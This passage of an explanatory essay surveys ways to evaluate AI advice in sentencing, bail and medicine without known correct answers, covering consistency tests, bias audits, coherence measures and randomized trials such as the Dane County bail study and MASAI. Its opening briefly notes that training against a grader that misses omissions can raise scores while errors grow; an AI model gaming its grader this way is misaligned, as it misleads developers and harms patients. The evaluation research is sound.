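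The errors a grader misses matter more once developers use its scores to choose between systems. Suppose one version of the software invents a minor detail in every tenth note, and another leaves out an emergency instruction in every tenth note. A grader that detects invented details but not omissions will score the second version higher, and the developer will release it. If the developer then trains the next version on the grader's scores, omissions may become more common while the scores improve.

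Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who have not seen the scores compare the new version with the old one on cases that were not used to develop it. They also want clinicians to review a random sample of the notes that the grader passed. If clinicians read 200 such notes and found an important omission in 10, the developer could estimate that about 5% of all passed notes had one, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%.

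## Tests of AI advice that need no correct answer

Experts can agree with one another and all be wrong. Researchers can avoid relying on experts' answers by checking whether an AI system's own answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a sentencing program recommends ten months in prison for a burglary, but only eight if the same burglar has a longer criminal record. At least one of these recommendations must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct sentence.

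In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave an early general account of such tests for AI systems whose answers people cannot verify. The tester needs a rule that the correct answers to related cases must satisfy, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, if it is right to release a defendant with three convictions, it is right to release the same defendant with two. If a system would release the defendant with three convictions but not with two, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the test does not show which.

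Three kinds of rule are useful in both medicine and sentencing.

| Change to the case | What the answer should do | Medical example | Sentencing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact changes | Stay the same | A new name on an X-ray does not change the diagnosis | A new surname does not change the sentence |
| The symptom or offence gets worse | Not become milder | A fall in blood oxygen does not lower the estimated risk of death | An additional theft does not shorten the sentence |
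| Nothing changes | Stay the same | The same X-ray gets the same diagnosis twice | The same case file gets the same sentence twice |

Contradictions set a minimum for the number of errors. If a tester tries 100 separate pairs of cases and finds a contradiction in 20, at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, and all 200 could be.

This reasoning assumes, as Fluri and colleagues do, that each case has a correct answer. If several prison terms could be deserved and a program recommends ten months for a man and eight for a woman in identical circumstances, neither term is necessarily wrong, but there is still no good reason for the difference.

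### When a worse case gets a milder answer

Fluri and colleagues tested bail decisions with the records of 1,560 suspects, which journalists had collected to investigate COMPAS. They created ten versions of each record that were clearly better or worse than the original, for instance by changing the charge from a misdemeanour to a felony. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one.

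The model gave 17,160 answers, covering eleven versions of each suspect, and the test proves only that at least 78 answers, less than half of one percent, were wrong. The true number could be much higher, because a model that wrongly denied bail to everybody would never give inconsistent answers.

In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) applied the same kind of rule to heart disease. They trained three simple models on a public collection of 303 patients and tested them on 61. The models ranked patients well, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90. But when the researchers increased each patient's ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate poor blood supply, every model lowered its risk estimate for at least 77% of the patients.

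The error may be in the data rather than the models. The original data record heart disease in 139 of the 303 patients, or 46%, but Wu and colleagues give the share as 54.5%. That is almost exactly the share without the disease, so the labels in their copy of the data may have been reversed. If so, the models had learned to predict the absence of heart disease, and their estimates should have fallen. The AUC could not have revealed the mistake, because the labels used for testing would have been reversed too, but a test that doesn't use the labels could.

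Wu and colleagues also planted an error by reversing the sign of every patient's blood pressure. The AUCs changed by at most 0.007, but a simpler safeguard exposed the error. Their software rejects impossible values, such as a blood pressure of −115, so it rejected all 61 patients before comparing any answers.

### Asking the same question again

The easiest test is to repeat a question and check whether the answer changes. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes an experiment in which four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, performed each legal task 1,000 times. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge. On complex tasks overall, the best model's reasoning and conclusion matched only 57% of the time. Even on simpler tasks, the most consistent model reached a different conclusion about once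 in fifteen attempts.

If a question has one right answer, asking it repeatedly can also reveal an upper limit on a system's accuracy. Suppose a program considers the same defendant 100 times and recommends prison 60 times and a fine 40 times. It was right at most 60 times. A court could make the advice much more stable by running the program 100 times and using the most common answer. But if a fine was the right sentence, the court would then get the wrong answer almost every time instead of 60% of the time.

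Repeating the same question also helps testers interpret the other tests. If a system changes its diagnosis in 10% of cases when the question is repeated unchanged, and in 14% when the patient's ethnicity is altered, most of the 14% is probably noise. Testers therefore need to repeat the original question as well as the altered one, and to check whether the diagnoses tend to shift in one direction.

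### Changing the defendant or the patient

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments on sentencing in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 features that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. They then tested 16 language models on the resulting 177,100 versions. With the models set to be as predictable as possible, changing a feature changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average.

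Some of these changes were noise, so Hu and colleagues also looked for features that consistently made sentences longer or shorter. They found more such features than chance would explain in 14 of the 15 models they tested at that setting. When the defendant's sex made a difference, for example, women generally got shorter sentences, as earlier research had found in real courts. Larger and newer models did no better, although most of the models in the study were small or medium-sized.

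Models whose sentences were closer to the real courts' sentences tended to show more of these systematic differences. A court that chose an AI system for its agreement with past judges might therefore choose one that also copied any harsher treatment of some groups.

A model's explanations may not show that it treats groups differently. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All* analyses 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, heterosexual defendants got longer sentences than LGBTQ defendants, but no explanation mentioned sexual orientation. Someone who read the explanations one at a time would have had no reason to object, because the difference appeared only when the researchers compared defendants.

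Medical advice can change in the same way. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different social description of the patient. The models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports an audit of advice on dental X-rays. Adding demographic details changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnosis more often than GPT-5.4's (14.1% of comparisons versus 7.4%), but changed its treatment plan less often (2.0% versus 9.0%).

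Testers also find more inconsistencies when they search harder. Fluri and colleagues reworded facts in 500 human rights cases without changing their meaning, then gave the reworded cases to a model that predicted whether a country had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only if the model had been close to undecided, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

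### Who decides what is irrelevant

Deciding which facts should make no difference is itself a legal or medical judgement. In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) asked two models to sentence shoplifters under Polish law. They varied the defendant's sex, the number of children, and the value of the stolen item (from 1,000 to 10,000 zlotys), and treated all three as legally irrelevant. They reported significant differences in sentences, particularly for women with children.

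Sex is a reasonable choice, but the other two are doubtful. Poland's Criminal Code requires courts to consider the extent of a crime's harmful consequences and the offender's personal circumstances, so a judge could give a longer sentence for a more valuable item, or a shorter one to a parent whose children would suffer. The value of the item would better suit a test of whether a worse offence ever gets a milder sentence. Hu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by leaving out cases where the law makes a feature relevant, as it does the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

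Medicine has similar difficulties. Wu and colleagues counted a model as wrong if its estimate of heart disease changed with the patient's sex, which happened for 28% to 87% of patients, depending on the model. But men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women, so a model that ignored sex would probably be less accurate. It can be harder to tell whether a social trait should affect the advice. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, the odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were about 1.5 times as high for unemployed patients. The difference could reflect a stereotype, or it could be a sensible response to the higher rate of depression among unemployed people.

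Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing cases carefully. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports a test that used complaints such as coughs and sore throats, which have little connection with a patient's income or education. The researchers ran each version 25 times, which also helps separate the effect of a trait from random variation.

### Sympathy for a war crimes defendant

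Whether a fact is relevant can depend on one's view of judging. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had conducted with 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal by a general whom a tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the general's support was specifically directed at those crimes.

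Spamann and Klöhn had some judges read about a general who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. They separately varied whether the judges received an earlier decision that supported upholding the conviction or one that supported overturning it. Posner and Saran gave each of the four resulting versions to GPT-4o 25 times. The table shows how often the judges and the model upheld the conviction.

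| | Earlier decision supports upholding | Earlier decision supports overturning |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, sympathetic general | 40% | 83% |
| Judges, unsympathetic general | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, sympathetic general | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, unsympathetic general | 96% | 72% |

The judges upheld 56% of the sympathetic general's convictions and 93% of the unsympathetic general's. GPT-4o upheld 90% and 84%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It responded more to the earlier decision, upholding 98% of convictions when that decision supported upholding them and 76% when it suggested overturning them. It still did not follow precedent strictly, since it upheld most convictions in both cases. Oddly, the judges upheld convictions more often when the earlier decision suggested overturning them, perhaps because there were only about eight judges for each version.

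Legal formalists think judges should apply only the law. By that standard, GPT-4o did better, because the general's later regret has no bearing on what the prosecution must prove. Legal realists point out that judges also respond to what seems fair or sensible, and some realists think they should, because rules can't anticipate every case. For these realists, a judge who is moved by a defendant's character may be correcting for the law's rigidity. Posner and Saran conclude that no objective standard can show whose decisions were better.

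They nevertheless see one sign that GPT-4o did worse. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment had made similar decisions to GPT-4o's, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. But this is weak evidence, because students might apply a precedent as well as a judge does and still lack other skills a judge needs, such as assessing a witness.

The relevance of remorse also depends on the decision. Posner and Saran note that a judge might take the general's regret as evidence about his state of mind at the time of the crimes, which would make it legally relevant even to the conviction. Many courts treat remorse as a reason for leniency in sentencing, so an AI system that ignored it there could be making a legal error, even though ignoring it looks like a virtue in the appeal.

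Among newer models, Llama 4 Scout was influenced by sympathy, Gemini 3 Pro was not, and GPT-4.1 was influenced at one setting for randomness but not at another. GPT-4o received the full statement of facts and lawyers' briefs, which contained the sympathetic details. It therefore seems unlikely that it missed those details because it worked partly from summaries, as Posner and Saran suggest it may have. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, used 20 models to simulate jurors and found that making an emotional statement could count against a defendant.

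### A program that gives everyone five years

A program that recommends five years in prison for every offence would be useless, but it would pass all three kinds of test. Its answer stays the same when the defendant's surname changes, never gets milder when the crime gets worse, and is identical every time. It would fail a stricter test that required a longer sentence for murder than for shoplifting, but a program that doubled every deserved sentence would pass even that.

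A system must therefore pass every valid test to be right in every case, but passing does not guarantee that it is right. A system that fails some tests can still be useful. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, should evaluate certain chess positions identically when the board is rotated or mirrored. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 of these positions and found that its evaluations differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of them. Each failure proves that Leela made a mistake, but a chess player would still be wise to take its advice. Similarly, a diagnostic system that is right 95% of the time and sometimes contradicts itself is much better than one that consistently diagnoses every patient as healthy.

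Improvement on one test also doesn't guarantee improvement on another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of future events and of their opposites, which should add up to 100%. Prompting it to consider both questions together reduced the share of large contradictions from 10.9% to 2.9%. But in a second test, which reworded questions without changing their meaning, the same prompting increased the share of large differences between answers from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a system to pass a published set of tests may therefore not make it more consistent in general.

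### Choices that fit beliefs and values

A more demanding test is whether a system's advice fits its own estimates and aims. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance of a urinary infection, and its developers have set it to treat a missed infection as nine times as bad as an unnecessary antibiotic. The expected harm of withholding the drug is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, and that of giving it is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Advice to withhold the drug would contradict those figures, whether or not the patient turned out to have an infection. Withholding would fit the system's aims only if it estimated the chance of infection at below 10%.

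Decision theorists call the underlying standard expected utility. A person or system meets it by choosing the option with the best average result, after weighting each possible result by its probability. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, developed a way to measure how closely choices follow this standard when the tester sees only the choices and has to infer the beliefs and values behind them. In Helzner's model, the chance of choosing option r is

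e^(αU(r)) ÷ the sum of e^(αU) over all the options,

where U is an option's expected utility and α measures how strongly the choices respond to it. If two options differ by one unit of utility, the better one is chosen 50% of the time when α is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5.

In simulations, a realistic number of choices could give a good estimate of α, but not separate estimates of the beliefs and values. A system that often withholds antibiotics may assign infections a low probability, or it may give little weight to missing one. A doctor would want to know which, because a lab culture can help check the probability but not the weight.

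Helzner points out that perfectly coherent choices can disagree with an answer key. A sentencing program that placed no value on a defendant's freedom could coherently recommend the maximum sentence whenever that might prevent a crime. The test would show that the program pursued its aims well, but people would still have to decide whether those aims were acceptable.

### Checking a sentence factor by factor

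Judges can learn more from a recommendation if they can see its parts. If they know only that two recommended prison terms contradict each other, they can't tell where the error is. Suppose a program starts at twelve months for an offence, adds three for a previous conviction and subtracts four for a guilty plea, to reach eleven. A judge can look up the conviction and the plea. If the conviction belongs to someone else, the judge knows which part is wrong and that the program's method would give eight months without it.

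*Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) describes a model for Chinese courts that takes a legal starting point, adjusts it for features of the case and keeps the result within the statutory range. *Beyond black boxes and biases* (2025) recommends a separate AI system for each sentencing factor, so that judges can check each assessment. It uses Indonesia's guidelines for corruption offences as an example.

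A language model could also do the checking. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), a model reads the facts of a case and a list of proposed factors, such as a confession or repeat offending, and scores the whole list from 1 to 10 for how well the facts support it. Because the model gives only one score, a list with nine true factors and one invented conviction might still score well, even though the conviction could add more to the sentence than any other factor.

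Checking each factor separately works best for questions of fact. A court file can show whether the defendant pleaded guilty, but not whether the plea should reduce the sentence by four months or two. Separate checks can also miss overlaps between factors. If one system adds three months for a previous conviction and another adds three because the defendant seems likely to reoffend, the conviction may have been counted twice.

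Lau and Biedermann, in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*, suggest showing judges the past cases most similar to the current one. A judge who sees that the five closest cases ended in fines would have reason to question an AI's recommendation of ten months in prison. But the developer must decide what makes cases similar, and the earlier fines may have been too lenient.

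### Comparing a new system with the old one

A hospital or court usually has to choose between an AI system and its existing way of working, so it may be enough to know which is riskier. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for making this comparison without knowing the correct answers. It covers how stable each system's answers are, how well and efficiently each performs measurable tasks, and how the two fare in structured contests, such as trying to persuade each other. One system counts as better only if it is no worse on any of the evaluators' chosen measures and better on at least one. Otherwise, the evaluators should call the two incomparable and say what further evidence would help.

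Chen and colleagues tried part of the framework on an organisation where two people score each application and a third steps in if their scores differ too much. They considered replacing one of the two with an AI system, and had it score each application ten times. Its scores were stable, but it agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with one another. Using it also changed how often a third reviewer was needed. The published results include no figures, so the size of these differences is unclear.

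The framework treats stable answers as a sign of lower risk, so it would favour a program that sentences everyone to five years unless another measure counted against it. Contests of persuasion are also a doubtful guide, since medical students found explanations persuasive even when the AI's advice was wrong. Chen and colleagues also assume that the existing process carries a tolerable risk. That may be reasonable for an organisation that reviews applications, but it is harder to accept for courts, where judges' sentences for the same case can differ by years.

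## Measuring the effect of AI advice over many cases

The most direct way to compare AI-assisted decisions with the existing process is to run both at once and randomly choose which cases get the advice. Suppose a computer scores every defendant in a bail court but shows the judge the score in only half of the cases, picked at random. With enough cases, the two groups of defendants will be similar on average in age, poverty and dangerousness, and even in ways that nobody recorded. If the judge makes fewer errors with the score, by more than chance would explain, the score must be the reason.

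Errors are easy to count when every outcome becomes known. A hospital could show doctors an AI prediction of urinary infection for half of their patients, send every patient's urine sample for culture, and count the wrong prescriptions in each group. In bail cases, no one can tell which detentions were needless, so researchers cannot calculate the misclassification rate for either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that researchers can still calculate the difference between the two rates.

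### How the unknown part cancels

Suppose a judge decides whether to release or detain the defendant in 1,000 cases with AI advice and 1,000 without it. With the advice, the judge releases 700 people, and 105 of them miss court or commit a crime. Without it, the judge releases 650, and 91 of them do.

Let s be the number of people in each 1,000 who would do no harm if released. Nobody knows s, because it includes people who stayed in jail. With the advice, the judge released 595 of these people and needlessly detained the other s − 595.

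| Per 1,000 cases | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 650 |
| Released and did harm | 105 | 91 |
| Released and did no harm | 595 | 559 |
| Detained but would have done no harm | s − 595 | s − 559 |
| Total errors | s − 490 | s − 468 |

Random assignment makes s the same in both columns, apart from chance differences. It therefore disappears when we subtract one total from the other:

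(s − 490) − (s − 468) = −22.

The advice lowered the number of errors by 22 per 1,000. In general, if H is the number of harmful releases and G the number of harmless ones, the change in errors is

(H with advice − H without) − (G with advice − G without).

Everything in this formula is in the court's records, but the error rates themselves remain very uncertain. At least 595 people would do no harm if released, since the judge released 595 who did none. At most 895 would do no harm, since 105 of those released did harm. The number of errors is therefore between 105 and 405 with the advice, and between 127 and 427 without it. But the two totals differ by 22 whatever the true value of s.

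The figure of 22 is a net result, so no one can name the 22 people. The advice may have led the judge to release 50 more people and changed nothing else, which would mean that 36 decisions improved and 14 got worse. Or it may have led the judge to release 90 people who would otherwise have stayed in jail and to detain 40 who would otherwise have gone free. Each defendant had only one hearing, so no one can tell from the records which happened.

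### Assumptions and values

For this calculation, researchers must assign the advice at random, and the advice must affect what defendants do only through the judge's decision. Researchers don't have to know why the judge released some people and detained others, or to have recorded everything the judge saw. The second condition would fail if the judge told a defendant that the computer had rated them high-risk and the warning itself changed their behaviour. It would also fail if the advice led the judge to order more drug testing or monitoring for the people released, which could also change their behaviour.

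The advice in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who has seen many scores may start to guess the score in cases where none is shown, so the advice can influence those decisions too. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests in their trial, partly to make this assumption more plausible.

Adding the two kinds of error together also involves a value judgment, because it treats a needless detention as exactly as bad as a harmful release. If a needless detention is instead w times as bad, the 14 additional harmful releases and 36 fewer needless detentions in the example change total harm by 14 − 36w. When w is 1, total harm falls by 22, as before. When w is 0.2, so that a harmful release is five times as bad as a needless detention, total harm rises by 6.8. The advice reduces total harm only if w is above about 0.39, so two people who accept every number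 in the table could still disagree about whether the court should keep using it.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between releasing defendants on a signature and requiring cash bail. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system that uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. For example, a charge already pending at the time of arrest adds three points to the score for new crime. A formula then converts the scores into a recommendation. A computer did this for every case from mid-2017 to 2019, but judges saw the result only in randomly selected cases.

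The data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the advice and 75.5% with it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. So the judge paid some attention to the advice. But the share of people released on a signature was about 75% with or without the advice, which suggests that the advice made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others.

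Ben-Michael and colleagues have published the counts needed to run the formula.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signature | 705 | 705 |
| Of those released, committed a new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Of those released, missed court | 218 | 221 |
| Of those released, committed a new violent crime | 36 | 44 |

For new crimes of any kind, the numbers per 1,000 cases give

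(213.1 − 223.8) − (530.6 − 523.9) = −17.4,

or about 17 fewer errors with the advice. The same calculation gives about 8 more errors for missed court dates and 20 more for violent crimes. Chance could easily produce differences of this size in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and records, and found no significant change in the error rate for any of the three outcomes.

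This is weak evidence that the advice made no difference. For new crimes, the raw counts give a plausible range from about 90 fewer errors per 1,000 to about 55 more. A trial of this size could reliably detect only a change of roughly 100 errors per 1,000 or more. Detecting an improvement of 22, as in the earlier example, would take about 14,000 cases in each group. The published results are also interim, covering around 40% of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method.

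The measure of error depends only on what a person would do if released on a signature, so it counts a demand for cash as correct whenever that person would then have committed a crime. But demanding cash doesn't always prevent the crime, since people who pay the deposit go free. In the cases without advice, the judge demanded cash from 238 people, and 53 of them still committed a new crime. Some of those demands may count as correct even though they didn't prevent a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that accounting for what a person would do under either decision would generally require stronger assumptions.

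### The score without the judge

A county might also want to know how well the score would do without a judge. No defendant in the trial had bail set that way, but the computer calculated a recommendation for everyone, so researchers can at least put limits on its performance.

The logic is easiest to see if we count only violent crimes as failures. In the 943 cases without advice, the judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail. Only 36 of all the people released committed a violent crime, so the score was wrong about at least 159 of the 195, and the judge about at most 36. In the other 89 cases, the judge demanded cash and the score recommended release, and nobody knows which was right. But even if the judge was wrong in all 89, the judge made at most 125 errors, while following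 the score alone would have led to at least 159, at least 34 more.

This comparison puts the score at a disadvantage because it leaves out missed court dates and lesser crimes, which the score is also meant to prevent. Ben-Michael and colleagues examined those outcomes separately and found that the score alone would still have demanded cash needlessly more often than the judge did. It was less clear whether the score would have made more errors overall, because it might also have prevented more harmful releases. For new crimes of any kind, the evidence favoured the judge only if one considers a needless demand for cash at least 1.78 times as bad as a harmful release.

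Part of the score's harshness may come from the threshold the county chose. The formula that turns scores into recommendations reflects local resources and how much risk officials will tolerate, so a county could make the advice more lenient without changing the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model that is now several generations old, and it was also harsher than the judge.

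They then looked for the kinds of cases where showing the judge the score would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks. They estimated that this would lower the misclassification rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Why sentencing is harder to test

Bail suits this method because the judge mainly has to predict whether the person would miss court or commit a crime if released, and records later show what released people did. Demanding cash was an error if the person would have done neither without it.

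Sentencing has no such standard, because preventing new offences is only one of its purposes. If researchers showed the Malaysian sentencing recommendations to magistrates in a random half of all cases, the two groups of cases would still be alike, but they would have no agreed count of wrong sentences to compare.

The number of possible sentences adds to the difficulty. Ben-Michael and colleagues say their approach can be extended to decisions with more than two options. But someone would first have to specify how bad it is to give each kind of offender ten months, or twelve, and judges disagree about that.

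A randomised trial of sentencing advice could still be very useful, because it could show whether the advice makes sentences longer or shorter and whether it narrows the gap between strict and lenient magistrates. It might find, for example, that the advice cut average sentences from ten months to nine with no visible change in reoffending, but it would not show whether the offenders deserved the tenth month.

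### Risk scores in ordinary courts

Researchers can rarely randomise what judges see, so most of the evidence on sentencing comes from places that started using a tool. Virginia began giving judges risk scores for some felony sentences in the early 2000s. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. If the scores had helped judges lock up the right people, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

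One reason may be that judges went easy on young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. This is a mistake if the only goal is to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac point out that researchers who ignore this conflict may overestimate how often judges make prediction errors. It also limits how much a risk score can achieve, since age is one of the score's most informative inputs and judges are reluctant to use it against the young.

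The Virginia study is weaker than a randomised trial in one respect. When a whole state adopts a tool, policing or prosecution may change at about the same time, so researchers have to separate the effects by comparing cases the tool covered with cases it didn't.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They used differences between strict and lenient judges to deal with the hidden outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

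This does not necessarily contradict the Dane County result, where the score alone tended to do worse than the judge, because the two studies involved different courts and different algorithms. An algorithm can also be good at ranking people by risk and still recommend cash bail far too often if officials have set its threshold too low. And a county whose judge is among the skilled 10% would get different results from a typical one. Neither study shows that judges in general should follow risk scores or that they should ignore them.

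The 90% figure is useful to a court in a way an average isn't, because it suggests that overriding the algorithm should be easier for some judges than for others. Even so, a judge in the bottom 90% will sometimes be right to override it.

### Testing doctors on published cases

Researchers run many more randomised trials of AI advice in medicine than in law. Some of the medical trials give doctors written cases and mark their answers against a known diagnosis, while others track what happens to real patients.

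The ALLIANCE trial, reported in September 2026, is an example of the written kind. Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model with European approval for medical use, with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that each physician diagnosed three patients from published case reports. One had Cogan syndrome, a rare disease that affects the eyes and ears, one had dermatomyositis, and one had familial Mediterranean fever. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use the software. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah shows that the others could consult anything except a language model.

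| | With the software | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct, before consulting anything | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First choice correct, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among their top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the figures for doctors' accuracy before they consulted anything. Compared with those figures, the software did improve accuracy, by about as much as a search through ordinary references. It also took less than half the time, which is a benefit for a busy doctor. The software's apparent advantage in the top-three results could be due to chance.

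The physicians' overconfidence is more worrying. Those with the software were right 33% of the time, but their confidence averaged 57%. They were also overconfident before using it, with 39% confidence and 22% accuracy, and the control group showed the same pattern. Knitza and colleagues also saw signs that physicians relied too heavily on the software, which by itself was right exactly as often as the physicians who used it.

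With only about 120 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction. The result also depends heavily on the choice of three rare diseases, because a model that was good at diagnosing Cogan syndrome would have gained a third of the marks from that disease alone. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, found quite a different result. Students who used a language model were more accurate than students with conventional resources, but they took longer (505 seconds per case against 287). The two trials had different participants and AI tools, so their results may not conflict, but a hospital manager who had read only one of them could easily form the wrong idea of what AI assistance does.

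The great advantage of written cases is that the answer is known and every doctor sees the same patient. Because the doctors' decisions don't affect any real patient, such a trial can show that a doctor named the right disease, but not whether a patient would have got treatment sooner, suffered from an unnecessary test, or recovered anyway.

### Following patients instead

The largest completed trial to follow patients is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers.

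*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. An interval cancer is a reasonable sign that screening missed something, although some of these tumours may have grown too recently to be visible. The researchers could count these cancers without asking a panel of experts to decide what the mammograms showed or giving a definitive test to every woman with a normal result.

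There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are thus compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial shows that AI-supported screening reduces radiologists' workload and is unlikely to be much worse than the usual procedure on this measure, but it does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

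Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The published rates and percentages imply roughly the following numbers of women.

| | AI group | Usual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
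| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups were alike at the start, so most of the other 65 must be tumours that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some tumours of this kind will probably be found later in the women who had the usual procedure, and finding them earlier may be valuable. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis. These extra diagnoses raise the share of cancers found at screening whether or not they help anyone. If AI had found the same 76 cancers and prevented no interval cancers, that share would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%.

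Some results are encouraging. The improvement held for invasive cancers, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present the interval-cancer comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the differences. Further rounds of screening would help show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier than they otherwise would have been.

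Such trials have to be very large because interval cancers are rare. Confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women would take about 590,000 women in each group. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has started a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. That would still be too few to detect this difference reliably.

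It also matters what a trial assigned at random. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms were normal but whom an AI system judged to be at high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth as many "early detection failures" as those who did not. This is strong evidence that an MRI helps women whom the AI system selects. But the system had flagged the women in both groups, so the result doesn't show that it selects women better than a doctor or a simple rule based on age and breast density would.

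### When the effect changes with use

A doctor may treat AI advice very differently after a year of using it than on the first day. Some doctors come to accept it without thinking, some tire of alerts and ignore them, and some learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in any way.

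Their July paper separates four effects that a single average can hide. Suppose a doctor's patients do well at the following rates, depending on whether the doctor has AI advice today and whether the doctor had it before.

| | No advice today | Advice today |
|---|---|---|
| Never had advice before | 80% | 86% |
| Always had advice before | 76% | 83% |

The immediate effect is the change when a doctor first gets the advice, here a gain of 6 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change from getting used to it, here a loss of 3 points, perhaps because the doctor has stopped checking. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 3 points, which is the difference between a hospital that always uses the advice and one that never does. The skilling effect compares experienced users whose advice has been taken away with doctors who never had it. Here the experienced users do 4 points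 worse, which would suggest that they have lost some of their own skill.

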